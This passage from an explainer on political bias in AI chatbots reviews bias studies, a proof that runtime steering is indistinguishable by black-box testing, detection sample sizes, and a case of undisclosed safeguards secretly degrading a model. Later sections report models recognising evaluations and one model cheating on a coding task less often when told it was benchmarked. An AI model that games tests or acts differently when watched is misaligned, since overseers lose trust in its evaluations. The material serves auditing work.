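When the study came out, Laurentia Romaniuk, who works on model behaviour at OpenAI, responded that with such a powerful tool "you have to be willing to share how you're steering the model", according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The researchers replied that they had measured how users perceive the models' default slant, not the companies' motives.

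Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, reports a later round of the survey, covering the major models released by late summer 2025. Grok now came out as the most left-leaning, and Gemini was again the exception. Hall also reports that when language models grade political slant, their grades frequently differ from the public's. This weakens the companies' own tests, which rely on such grades. (Hall advises Meta, which makes the Llama models, on unrelated matters.)

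### The Washington Post's six models

In June 2026 The Washington Post put political questions to six newer models and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

| Model | Company | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
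| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude did so in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Even Arya leaned left more often than right, although Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model on "conservative principles". Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on trans rights that matched Elon Musk's public position.

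When asked about higher taxes on the wealthy, GPT-5.5 backed them. OpenAI's Model Spec gives almost the same question as an example of one a model should answer without taking a side, so the response did not meet the company's own standard.

The test is fairly coarse. An answer with five arguments for one side and one sentence for the other would contain both sides, so Gemini's 93% doesn't show that it gave them equal weight. The sample may also be small, since 30 is the lowest number of answers per model that fits all the percentages. If the Post did use 30, Claude and Grok were only one answer apart.

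The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model could lose marks for being accurate. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the methodology is unsound. These objections are weaker for taxes and the death penalty, where the dispute is largely about values. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

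### Writing tasks in Sweden

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, reached a much milder conclusion before Sweden's election in September 2026. The researchers collected 107 policy issues, almost all worded as proposals such as "Sweden should adopt the euro". They took 97 of these from online quizzes that match voters with parties, which also gave them each party's position. They combined every issue with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a social media caption, and wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each task. They sent six models 148,302 prompts in total.

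A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored each answer from +2 (only supported the proposal) through 0 (balanced) to −2 (only opposed it). With neutral wording, OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues, Gemini on 43 and Grok on 9. The Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, were closest to all six models on average, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

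Grok differed most from the rest, especially on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this difference to Musk's statement that he wanted a model closer to his own views. The texts are consistent with that explanation but cannot confirm it.

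The prompts meant to be neutral were not very neutral, which weakens the finding that the models favour no party. One example in the paper is a request for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals under this wording. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83), which the left tends to favour, and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which the nationalist Sweden Democrats favour. A model that agrees with most proposals will agree with some from each side, so it will look centrist when compared with the parties.

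The study's distance measure also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Parties receive 1 or −1 for a mild position and 2 or −2 for a strong one, so a model that scored 0 on everything would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's politics. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that a score near zero can come from either balanced answers or one-sided answers that cancel out. Their human check of a sample of 540 automated labels is also unfinished.

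The comparison between models is more reliable because all six received the same prompts. On gender, Grok opposed the third category but strongly supported repealing the Act, so a tendency to agree with prompts cannot explain both answers.

### Which governments models will criticise

A chatbot can also favour governments over their critics, which a test of left-right bias would miss. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten models from six companies for this bias. The Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content, chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In March 2026 it sent each model seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in each place and collected 13,524 answers.

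Two of the requests were for a critical protest flyer and a satirical poem. On average, the models refused 14% of these for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
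| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally, but it refused nearly a quarter of requests for both. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, and the two Claude models refused most often there. Taiwan protects free speech, so its own laws cannot explain this, but its dispute with China might.

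The reasons the models gave were unreliable. Some said they had a policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

The gap between the two groups appeared only in requests for flyers and poems. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions about the authorities, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. They also refused more than 90% of requests that involved violence, wherever the target was.

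The Board used only English, switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. People using the ordinary apps may therefore see more or fewer refusals. The gap still matters for claims of equal treatment, and Anthropic's test would probably miss it because that test mostly covers American politics.

### Why the results conflict

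The ranking of the three companies below changes from one test to the next. The last row comes from Phan and colleagues, who compared how models write about counterpart topics such as capitalism and socialism. In that row, a higher percentage means more equal treatment.

| Source | What it measured | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues | Slant seen by Americans, first round | Most left-leaning | Close to neutral | Second most left-leaning |
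| Washington Post | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | 80% | 7% | 40% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Issues with mostly balanced text | 77 of 107 | 43 of 107 | 9 of 107 |
| Oversight Board | Refusals, permissive and restrictive places | 23% and 24% | 1% and 30% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0% and 0% |
| Phan and colleagues | Equal tone across counterpart topics | 38.0% | 40.5% | 25.2% (Grok 4.3) |

OpenAI's model is the most one-sided in the Post's test but the most balanced in the Swedish one. The type of request may explain much of this difference. The Post asked political questions, which a model can answer by picking a side. Many of the Swedish tasks, such as "explain" or "write a report on", invite a survey of the arguments. The researchers have not yet compared the types of text, so this explanation is untested.

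A third method, questionnaires with fixed answers, gives unstable results. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has four degrees of agreement to choose from for each of 62 statements. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave it to eight small open models in 14 languages and 300 set-ups. Most of the models were on the libertarian left on average, but their positions changed with the wording of the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether they had to write freely before choosing. Random answers average out at the centre of the compass, so a weak model can look moderate merely because its answers barely depend on the questions.

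Two Nordic studies suggest how much a test's format can affect its results. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a test in which models had to take positions on statements from Danish candidate quizzes. The Swedish team turned statements from the same kind of quiz into writing tasks and found no clear preference for a party. The two teams tested partly different models, so the format may not be the only reason their results differed.

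Small differences in wording matter too. The Swedish study inserted its issues into fixed templates. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared such prompts with ones that a language model wrote to imitate real users. Three people ranked the prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. They put real prompts first 39% of the time, imitations 36% and templates 25%. In a trial with two widely used models, neutrally worded templates exaggerated the lean in whatever direction the inserted phrase pointed. This is consistent with the agreement with both gender proposals in the Swedish study. Models also ranked the prompts, and they distinguished the templates more sharply than the people did. A model may therefore recognise a test and answer differently, though Chalkidis did not test whether recognition changes the answers.

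The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six models' answers to survey questions with those of American Democrats and Republicans. On 500 especially partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered that share to 14–43%, while the matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

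Törnberg and Schimmel think the models may answer as if the questioner leans left by default. They asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, and when they gave no identity, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. If so, part of the measured left lean comes from tailoring answers to the presumed questioner. But the sentence they added is ambiguous, because a model could treat it as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Either way, a conservative user who mentions their politics may get quite different answers from the ones in a published test.

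What counts as the political centre differs by country. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 supported single-payer healthcare, which is a left-wing position in the United States. The same view would hardly stand out in Sweden, which already has tax-funded healthcare for everyone. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that all the models in a similar American study were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

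Differences between model versions explain less of the disagreement between tests than one might expect, because the Post's test, the Swedish study and the comparison by Phan and colleagues all included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The effect of versions is less clear for OpenAI, because the Post tested GPT-5.5 while the Swedish team used a model labelled "GPT Chat Latest". Grok's results are also more consistent than the headlines suggest. In the Post's test it leaned left overall but gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, and in both that test and the Swedish study it took conservative positions on gender.

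Web search can also change the answers. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models from three companies for voting advice in Japan, and all five recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although other left-leaning parties were available. The researchers attribute this to which websites the models could read. The party's pages are unusually open to AI systems, while major Japanese news outlets block them. Tests run without web search would miss this effect.

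Finally, researchers count different things as failures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok failed in a study by the company Forum AI. An answer could fail on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so the 90% is not a rate of political bias. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error.

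### Can OpenAI's 0.01% and the Post's 80% both be true?

The sharpest conflict is between OpenAI's estimate that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias and the Post's finding that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers were one-sided to the left. Wulfsohn (2026) writes in the Fox News article *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* that ChatGPT showed left-leaning bias "80% of the time". That wording makes the conflict look larger than it is, because the 80% is a share of answers to the Post's political questions, while OpenAI's figure is a share of all answers.

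Suppose ChatGPT behaves exactly as GPT-5.5 did in the Post's test. The share of all its answers that are one-sided then depends on how often people ask questions like the Post's:

| Answers that respond to such a question | One-sided answers as a share of all answers | Compared with OpenAI's 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 80 times as high |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08% | 8 times as high |
| 1 in 8,000 | 0.01% | The same |
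| 1 in 80,000 | 0.001% | A tenth |

Both figures can be right, even with the same definition of bias, if fewer than 1 in 8,000 ChatGPT answers respond to a question like the Post's. That rate is low but possible. Hall cites a survey estimate that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT about politics. If those people asked such a question in one of every thousand messages, and nobody else did, the rate would be about 1 in 5,000. One-sided answers would then make up 0.016% of all answers, slightly above OpenAI's limit.

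The definitions probably differ as well. The Post counted any answer that gave only one side's arguments, while OpenAI has not published its cut-off score. An earlier Decoder article describes an answer that openly agreed with a user's complaint about "endless wars" and scored 0.67 on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1. If OpenAI set its cut-off above that, such an answer would not have counted. The figures also describe different models, since OpenAI published its estimate in October 2025, eight months before the Post's test.

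Another OpenAI result is harder to reconcile with the Post's. OpenAI tested about 500 political questions and found little or no bias when the wording was neutral or calm. Both tests contained only political questions, so the rarity of such questions cannot explain the difference. GPT-5.5 may be more one-sided than the GPT-5 models OpenAI tested, OpenAI's grader may be more lenient than the Post, or the Post's questions may have put more pressure on the models to choose. The Post published its code, so OpenAI could check by running its own grader on the same questions.

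A voter who asks ChatGPT about the death penalty learns more from the Post's figure, for all its coarseness.

### Can training make the answers more even?

Phan and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity more freely than Islam, also tried to reduce such differences through training. For their test, they paired counterparts in American politics, such as Obama and Reagan or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models to argue for and against each one. One grader compares the two answers in a pair for 38 ways to slant a text, such as adding caveats for only one side, and another rates how helpful each answer is.

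The best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% for equal tone. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored similarly, at 38.0% and 40.5%, although the Post had found a very large gap between the same two versions. The results are compatible because Gemini may give both sides when a user asks a question, yet write a warmer tribute to one president than to another.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, on roughly 500 prompts for each of the two measures. Rewarding balance alone would have taught it to hedge everything, and rewarding helpfulness alone would have taught it to argue whatever the user wanted. For the prompts about balance, they therefore multiplied the two scores:

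reward = balance × helpfulness

An evasive answer earns little or nothing under this rule, however balanced it is. Qwen's score for equal tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of every commercial model in the comparison.

The training reduced the asymmetry, but at 61.5% a good deal of it remains. The researchers' "helpfulness consistency" measure is an average, so a model fully helpful to one side and useless to the other would score 50%, the same as a model half-helpful to both. An average of 95.1%, however, allows for little unequal treatment.

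The training and the test also used the same list of slanting techniques, so Qwen may have learned to avoid only those techniques. Some evidence suggests a broader effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the training and GPT-5.5 graded the results, and other graders ranked the models in the same order. In a separate test, Qwen also valued the lives of people from different racial and religious groups more equally after training.

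About a thousand prompts were enough to change the model this much. The balance grader rated each training answer from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), and the reward was highest at 3. A company could presumably train in a slant with a similar number of prompts by setting the target at 2 or 4.

### How long a result lasts

An independent test shows how one version of a model, accessed in a particular way, answered a set of questions on particular dates. Grok's results suggest how quickly such findings can go out of date. Americans rated xAI's models among the most left-leaning in 2025. In 2026, Grok 4.3 still leaned left overall in the Post's test, but it gave the most right-leaning answers of the models tested. In the Swedish study, it was more conservative than the other models on several migration, crime and gender issues. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found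 that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

Repeated results are more convincing. Across several versions, Gemini was the least slanted model in both rounds of the American survey and in the Post's test. This is fairly good evidence that Google's models avoid taking sides on direct questions about American politics, though the Oversight Board's results show that they don't do so for every kind of political request.

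An old test result may no longer apply to a model even if its name hasn't changed. "GPT Chat Latest", the label in the Swedish study, can refer to a different model from one month to the next. Bruinsma and colleagues therefore recorded the dates and exact identifiers of the models they used, and they don't assume that a model with the same label will behave the same way in the future.

Surveys of human readers are the hardest tests to keep current because, Harrison reports, studies as large as the American one are too expensive to run regularly. Hall suggests surveying small groups and training models to predict their ratings, but told Harrison in 2025 that AI could not yet predict them accurately. Automated tests are cheaper but go out of date just as fast. By August 2026, two months after the Post's test, ChatGPT was using a version of GPT-5.6, so the 80% figure may no longer apply.

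## Why can't testing the answers show what was done inside?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the outside researchers all relied on black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the questions put to a system and the answers it returns. If such a test finds a slant, the tester cannot tell from the answers alone whether the company accidentally trained its model on lopsided text or is pushing the answers in one direction while the model runs.

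### Two systems with the same answers

Camargo proves that a company can reproduce any pattern of answers by adding a bonus to the scores of favoured words. Suppose that at some point in an answer, a trained model gives a word w the probability P(w), and the company wants that probability to be Q(w). The company can always turn P into Q at runtime, as long as every word with a nonzero probability under Q also has one under P. This condition is easy to meet because the standard formula for converting scores into probabilities never produces an exact zero.

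The proof is short. Adding λs to a word's score multiplies its probability by e^(λs), after which the system rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The company chooses this bonus for each word:

s(w) = (1/λ) × ln(Q(w) ÷ P(w))

The multiplication then gives:

P(w) × e^(λs(w)) = P(w) × Q(w) ÷ P(w) = Q(w)

The values of Q already add up to 1, so the rescaling changes nothing and users get exactly Q. Another company could train a model whose own probabilities are Q and serve it without any intervention. The two systems would differ inside, but nobody could tell them apart by testing their answers.

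Camargo's regulation example shows how this works with numbers. Suppose model A, as trained, is equally likely to present a regulation as consumer protection or as a burden on business. For simplicity, we treat the framing as a single choice and set λ to 1.

| | Protection | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Model A as trained | 50% | 50% |
| Bonus added at runtime | +0.336 | −0.511 |
| Effect on the probability | × 1.4 | × 0.6 |
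| Model A as users get it | 70% | 30% |
| Model B, trained to 70/30 and left alone | 70% | 30% |

A tester who asks each system 1,000 times will get roughly 700 protection answers from both. With another million questions, the tester could measure the 70% more precisely but could not tell which system had the bonus.

The proof shows that such steering is possible, not that any company does it. Exact imitation would also take a lot of work, because the company would need the right bonus for every word in every context. A cruder bonus might leave traces, such as unusually frequent use of certain words. But a tester would need to know how the model writes without the bonus to recognise these traces, and outsiders rarely have an unmodified copy of a commercial model.

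Comparing ChatGPT's answers with those of an untouched copy could reveal a difference, but would not by itself show why. The cause could be a newer version of the model, a system prompt, web search, a steering vector or the settings for choosing words at random. Camargo therefore separates detecting a difference from attributing it to a cause. Open weights, published word probabilities or access to the company's code can help rule out some of these causes, but many commercial services return only text.

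The Oversight Board found that models refused more requests for flyers and poems criticising restrictive governments than for ones criticising permissive governments, but it could not determine why. It lists hidden biases in the training data, interactions between several methods of shaping a model's behaviour, and deliberate restrictions as possible causes. It warns that users may suspect government influence without being able to "know or disprove" it.

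Even a company that never intervenes at runtime cannot prove this by publishing more answers, because a company that does intervene could publish the same ones. The honest company would need other evidence, such as attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about which code and model the hardware is running.

### Partisan structure behind balanced answers

Camargo's two systems are hypothetical, but researchers have found something similar in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Its weights are open, so anyone can examine its internal workings. Meta published a base version, which has only had pre-training, and an Instruct version, which has also had post-training. Comparing the two shows what post-training did to the model's handling of party politics.

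The comparison needs a way to measure partisanship inside a model. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) builds one from 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the US Congress. Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, ran each tweet through the Instruct version and recorded the activity at each of its 32 layers as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam then trained a simple classifier to predict the author's party from those numbers. At layer 18, it gave a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. The classifier in effect defines a direction inside the model, with Republican language towards one end and Democratic language towards the other.

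When Tam asked the model which party an author belonged to, the model answered correctly 64.4% of the time. The gap between the two percentages suggests that the model's internal activity held more partisan information than its answers showed, although the percentages measure different things and some tweets, such as holiday greetings, contain no clue to the author's party.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) then gave both versions of Llama 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters such as how to cook a steak, and measured where each sentence fell along this direction.

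| | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The range was less than a quarter as large after post-training, and the text also changed. The base version took sides, though not always the same one. It wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The Instruct version described the Medicare proposal neutrally and summarised arguments on both sides of abortion.

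The partisan direction was still there in the Instruct version, even though someone testing its answers would reasonably conclude that the model is balanced. Tam had already shown in *The Amplifying Mirror* that this direction could still affect the text. With the same weights and prompt, the model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American "comprehensive health insurance coverage" when Tam amplified its activity one way along the direction, and called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers" when Tam amplified it the other way.

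These pushes did not always work as intended. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was pushed, and it sometimes invented quotations from real politicians. *The Neutral Mask* also reports narrower pushes, along themes such as anti-Biden rhetoric or progressive advocacy, which made the base version's text partisan but left the Instruct version's text balanced. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the writing without removing it. The disconnection seems incomplete, since the broader push did change the Instruct version's stance.

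A model has to distinguish Republican from Democratic arguments to summarise both fairly, so partisan structure inside it is not in itself bias. But that structure could begin to influence the model's answers again. A company could cause this with a steering vector, and Tam suspects that a long conversation in which users reveal their politics might have a similar effect. A test with short, anonymous questions would miss both.

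The evidence comes from one small, two-year-old model, and companies train their current models differently. Tam trained the classifier only on the Instruct version, so the base version's scores have no reliable partisan meaning, and the fourfold reduction depends on a measure designed for only one of the two versions. Scores from inside a model can also mislead. The Instruct version averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers favoured neither party. Tam attributes 68% of that figure to a constant that reflects the congressional tweets used in the analysis.

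Tests of answers can also miss biases unrelated to political parties. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an internal test that indicated substantial bias in credit scoring and court decisions for most models. The standard test of answers often suggested less bias or hardly any. One reason is that a tester can change "he" to "she" in a loan application but cannot list every other word that hints at gender. Probably at least as many words hint at political identity.

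### How many questions would it take?

Black-box tests can also miss an intervention because it is rare or slight. Suppose that it affects 0.03% of prompts, or 3 in 10,000. The rate comes from a real case, the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If a tester sends n random prompts, the chance that the intervention affects at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

| Random prompts | Chance of meeting the intervention at least once |
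|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9% |
| 500 | 14% |
| 2,700 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

OpenAI's political test had about 500 questions, and Anthropic's had 1,350 pairs of prompts, or 2,700 in total. All of these prompts are political, so the tests would be more likely to trigger an intervention aimed at politics than the table suggests. But a tester could trigger an intervention once without noticing it, because a single strange answer among 10,000 looks like ordinary randomness. A tester would need about 33,000 random prompts to expect ten such answers.

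A slight intervention poses another problem, because it may affect every answer on a subject and still be hard to see. Suppose that a model used to present regulation as protection 50% of the time, and a tester wants to know whether the rate has risen. The tester collects one group of answers from before the suspected change and another from after it. The number of answers needed in each group is roughly:

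n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power).

| Change in the rate | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | About 90 |
| 50% to 60% | About 380 |
| 50% to 55% | About 1,560 |
| 50% to 51% | About 39,000 |

Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. The formula also assumes that the grader never makes mistakes. If the grader mislabels one in ten answers of each kind, a change from 50% to 55% looks like a change from 50% to 54%, and the tester needs about 2,440 answers in each group.

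A tester who suspects a particular subject needs far fewer prompts if they ask about it directly. Suppose a company slants only its answers about wealth taxes, and one random prompt in 10,000 concerns them. Asking about wealth taxes 3,120 times, in two groups of 1,560, gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%. A tester using random prompts would need about 31 million of them to collect as many relevant answers.

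The difficulty is knowing which subjects to suspect. Testing 100 subjects separately for a shift of that size would take 312,000 answers, about twice as many prompts as the Swedish researchers sent. With a 5% false alarm rate, about five subjects would look slanted even if none were. A tester can confirm or dismiss these by repeating the test on them, but this can't reveal a slant on a subject that was never on the list.

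Language and the kind of user add further combinations. For *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) collected about 74,000 passages from 11 models in 16 languages. Prompt language explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in the models' neutral position as the choice of model did, so a good result in English may not hold in another language. Camargo adds that a company could vary the strength of an intervention according to what it knows about each user. A tester with a new account might never receive the version a regular user gets.

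### Why asking the model does not help

Asking a chatbot whether its company has told it to favour one side can't reliably show what the company did, because the model generates its explanation one token at a time, like any other answer. It has no access to the data that shaped its weights or to any bonus the company adds to its word scores. System prompts are a partial exception, because they are part of the model's input text and it sometimes leaks them.

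In the Oversight Board's tests, models sometimes gave unreliable explanations for their refusals. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer criticising the King of Thailand and mentioned the laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board had sent the request from Australia to servers mainly in the United States, where those laws do not apply. Claude Opus 4 gave four reasons for one refusal, including the risk to people who might use the material. Any of them might have played a part, but the Board regards them as, at best, clues to the model's training.

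Two papers from 2026 support this caution. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* reports that changing the framing altered what models said about their own state, even though that state stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that models' self-explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. It also points out that asking a model for an explanation can change the answer it was supposed to explain.

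However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help others, on average, to predict what the models will do next. About 7% of the explanations from leading models were highly misleading, meaning that every model that relied on the explanation made a wrong prediction, compared with about 15% for two very small models. Self-explanations therefore have some value, but mostly for predicting behaviour. If Claude says that it avoids taking sides on abortion, a user can reasonably expect it to do so in the next answer, but the statement does not show whether training, a system prompt or a filter is responsible.

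Testers can learn more about causes by changing one thing at a time. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model that interprets the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". If the model picks the generous interpretation, then changes its choice when researchers add only the word "secretly" to the prompt, they can attribute the change to that word, whatever explanation the model gives.

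Törnberg and Schimmel used the same logic when they added one sentence about the questioner's politics. This method can show which words in a question affect the answer, but outsiders cannot use it to test the parts of the system that the company controls, because they cannot remove a steering vector and ask the question again.

### When the company or the model knows the test

A company that knows the questions in advance can train its model to answer them well. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) calls it "trivial" to fine-tune a model so that it gives a chosen answer to a chosen question. Anthropic's prompt pairs are public, so a company could train on them, but nobody has shown that one has.

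A model's score on a public test can rise quickly even without cheating. Phan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts that were quite different from those in the public even-handedness test, and its score on that test rose from 82% to 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 90%. The training did make Qwen more balanced, but the trained model scored only 61.5% for equal tone on the researchers' own test. A model can therefore score nearly perfectly on one test and still show a lot of unequal treatment that the test does not measure.

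Models can also recognise that they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

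These scores show how well models can detect a test when asked to look for one, but not whether they look for one unprompted or act on what they find. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and their examples of real use came from public collections that may not resemble a company's traffic.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that newer models suspect they are being tested without being asked. Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

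In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment with a programming task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% without it, 53% with it). The author calls the result very tentative because it comes from a single task and a few days' work.

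None of these tests concerned politics. The most relevant political evidence comes from Törnberg and Schimmel, who gave models multiple-choice questions and asked them to describe the person asking. In 94% of 353 replies, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the question format. Yet when Törnberg and Schimmel introduced themselves as university auditors of AI, the share of answers that were closer to those of Democrats changed by no more than five percentage points for any model.

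That could mean recognising an audit has little effect on political answers. It could also mean the models were already treating the questioner as an auditor, so the introduction added no information. A better test would compare questions that look like an audit with the same questions placed within ordinary conversations, ideally modelled on real users' messages.

This problem can arise even if the model itself does not detect a test. A company could program the surrounding system to recognise published prompts or known testers' accounts and switch off an intervention for them. Testers can make this harder by keeping some questions private, using ordinary accounts and repeating the test at unannounced times.

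### Claims that black-box tests can refute

Black-box tests are much better at disproving a claim about behaviour than at proving one. If a company says its chatbot treats both sides equally, a well-documented pattern of unequal answers contradicts that claim. Camargo's proposition does not weaken this evidence, because users get the same unequal answers whether the slant comes from the weights or from a bonus added at runtime.

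For example, *Clash of Languages*, by Amayuelas and colleagues, found unequal treatment in 14.5% of its pairs of texts for and against a position. The unequal pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, and they favoured the same side in all 11 models. The study cannot explain why, but it is evidence against any claim that these models are even-handed on every subject and in every language. Likewise, the gap in refusals that the Oversight Board found counts against any claim that the models it tested criticise all governments equally readily.

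Failing a test is also stronger evidence of bias than passing is of balance. A model that has been trained for a test, or that recognises it, would usually score better, so a biased model can pass, but a balanced one is unlikely to fail for these reasons. Bad questions and careless graders can make a balanced model look biased, so testers should publish the prompts, the answers and the dates.

When the Washington Post found that GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy, OpenAI could have objected that the question was unfair or that the answer was rare. It could have tested both objections by asking the question a few hundred more times. The result would hold regardless of how the company trained the model or what it intended.

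## What hidden interventions have come to light, and how?

People can rarely detect a hidden intervention from a model's answers alone, but several have become public in other ways. In the most instructive case, which did not involve politics, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that made the model less useful for certain requests, and did not tell the people who sent them.

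### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched the model on June 9 in two forms with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. In the launch post, Anthropic listed three areas these safeguards covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). A request in any of these areas would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time this happened.

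The post did not mention a fourth area, "frontier LLM development", which appeared only in Section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. It covers work on the most advanced language models, such as building pre-training pipelines or designing AI chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a blog post from the following day, preserves the original wording. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand the request to a different model. Instead, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often extra ones that a company can attach to a model as needed.

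Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Most customers would therefore never have encountered it, but it might have affected the targeted organisations often. If nearly all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their answers. If they sent ten times the average, it would have weakened about 3%.

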